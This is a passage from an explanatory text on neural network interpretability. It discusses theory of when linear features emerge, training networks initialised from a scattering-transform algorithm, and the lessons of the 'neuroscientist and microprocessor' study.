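In terms of description length, whatever the explanation leaves out belongs to the correction term, $L(\text{network} \mid \text{explanation})$. An average score can't establish that this remainder is the harmless noise people often hope it is, because a mechanism that matters on one input in a million barely affects an average. A lack of visible structure can't establish that the remainder is harmless either, since structureless errors can still add up.

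How much can be left unexplained depends on the purpose of the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and add that one must also choose how to measure precision. An explanation that accounts for 96% of performance might be enough to nudge a model's behaviour, but it is a poor basis for a guarantee.

### When to expect linear features

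Theory can sometimes say when an assumption about trained networks should hold. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, do this for the linear representation hypothesis. Suppose a network sees red and blue squares and circles. Subtracting its average activations for red circles from those for red squares gives a direction for shape, $u_{\text{red}}$, and doing the same for blue objects gives $u_{\text{blue}}$. Yang and colleagues measure how well the two agree by the cosine of the angle between them:

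$$\alpha = \frac{u_{\text{red}}\cdot u_{\text{blue}}}{\|u_{\text{red}}\|\,\|u_{\text{blue}}\|}.$$

If $\alpha=1$, shape has the same direction for every colour, as the hypothesis requires. A classifier trained to recognise shape on red objects should then work better on blue ones.

They solve the training process exactly for a linear network with one hidden layer. The solution assumes that the output weights are always the best ones for the current hidden layer, and that the data treat the four kinds of object symmetrically. What spoils the agreement is an interaction between shape and colour, meaning anything that separates red squares and blue circles from the other two kinds. Let $\nu_x$ be the strength of this interaction in the inputs, divided by the strength of shape itself, and let $\nu_y$ be the same ratio for the outputs that the network learns to produce. At the end of training,

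$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}.$$

Depth helps when the target outputs are cleaner than the inputs. For example, $\nu_x=0.5$ and $\nu_y=0.02$ give 0.82, compared with 0.33 for the raw inputs, and with four hidden layers the final value would be 0.93. With no interaction in the targets, $\alpha$ reaches 1 even if the inputs are messy.

When the initial weights are small, $\alpha$ may come close to 1 during training and stay there for a long time before it settles at a lower value. Two researchers who examine the same network at different stages could therefore disagree about whether it represents shape linearly.

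For nonlinear networks with very wide layers and either of two kinds of activation function, Yang and colleagues prove that applying the function never brings a positive $\alpha$ closer to 1 and generally reduces it. With ReLU, clean targets no longer guarantee perfect agreement. In a simplified case, they guarantee it only if the interaction in the inputs is no stronger than shape.

A test of the theorem on the language model Gemma 4 E2B removed the nonlinearity from the MLP just before the measured activations. It used 18 translation concepts, such as the step from "man" to "hombre", with 80 word pairs for each. Agreement improved for all 18 concepts. Classifiers generalised at least as well for 17 of them, but the average gain was only about one percentage point. Gemma's activation function isn't one of the two in the theorem, so the result suggests that the law holds more widely. However,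 the test used a modified network, and a direction that is clearer there may not be the one the original network uses.

The formula turns a general hypothesis into conditions that researchers can check. Human-prepared classifier labels often meet these conditions. Next-word prediction is a harder case, because many continuations are possible and the interaction in the targets may not be small.

### Training that starts from an algorithm

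Researchers can also begin with a known algorithm and limit how far training moves away from it. In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) distinguish explaining a network's architecture from explaining the particular weights that training produces, and they want to do the latter. Many networks have an architecture that follows the steps of some algorithm, but this description applies equally to every setting of the weights.

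Their example is recognising textures, such as fabric or gravel. The starting algorithm is the scattering transform:

1. Apply wavelets to the image. These are small filters that each respond to detail of one size and direction.
2. Take the magnitude of each response.
3. Apply wavelets to the results and take magnitudes again, as often as required.
4. Average over the image. The averages describe its texture, regardless of where particular details occur.

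Zhang and colleagues set a network's initial weights $\Theta_0$ so that its feature extractor performs exactly these steps. They then train it on real images, which don't fit the idealised texture model perfectly. A penalty $\lambda\|\Theta-\Theta_0\|^2$ discourages the weights $\Theta$ from moving far. If the weights stay within a distance $R$ of $\Theta_0$ and the network is stable under small changes, the main term in their bound on the gap between training and test error is proportional to $R/\sqrt{M}$ for $M$ training images. Halving $R$ would therefore give about the same bound with a quarter of the images.

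On four image datasets, when training images were very scarce, the method beat the same network with random initial weights, the unchanged scattering transform, and another trainable network based on that transform. With more data, the other trainable network overtook the method on the dataset least like textures. Networks that changed less during training also tended to have smaller gaps between training and test performance.

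It is less clear how much of the original explanation holds after training. Zhang and colleagues report that the trained filters still look like wavelets, and claim only that the network "roughly retains" its interpretation. The original algorithm treats each colour channel separately, but training lets the network combine them. Some of what the network learns may therefore have no counterpart in the algorithm.

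A small distance between weights also doesn't ensure a small difference in method. In the hand-made network for hierarchical equality, changing the two coefficients of 0.99 to 1.01 would make the output neuron zero for every input, so the network would answer "true" to everything. The theorem guards against this failure by requiring stability and counting an answer as safe only if it leads by a margin, but these conditions don't protect the intermediate steps. To check the steps, one could swap the trained network's supposed texture statistics between images and see whether its answers change as the algorithm predicts.

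### A chip that people already understand

Even when a clean mechanism exists, a poor method can miss it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2016), Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip found in early home computers. They treated three video games, including Donkey Kong and Space Invaders, as the chip's behaviours. They removed transistors one at a time and found some whose loss stopped only one of the games. Each of these transistors takes part in some simple operation that the game happens to need, though someone who didn't know the chip might call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". The methods found plenty of structure in the data but did not recover how the chip processes instructions.

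The analogy with neural networks is close in two respects. Researchers with full access to either system still have to work out which description to look for, and ablating a part shows that it matters but not what it does. In the arithmetic study, Nikankin and colleagues went beyond ablation. They recorded which prompts activate each neuron and which answers it promotes, and used this to predict which prompts the model would do worse on when they switched that neuron off.

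The analogy is weaker on whether a tidy explanation exists. Engineers built the chip from adders, registers and other parts with separate jobs, so when these methods fail to explain it, the methods are at fault. When they fail on a trained network, the methods may be at fault, or the network may have no such parts.

Causal abstraction would help Jonas and Kording test hypotheses about the chip, but not come up with them. A researcher could use interchange interventions to test whether certain transistors store a carry bit, once someone has thought of the carry bit. Researchers can get such hypotheses from the engineers' plans for the chip, or from the source program for a compiled transformer. For most trained networks, they have to come up with hypotheses themselves.
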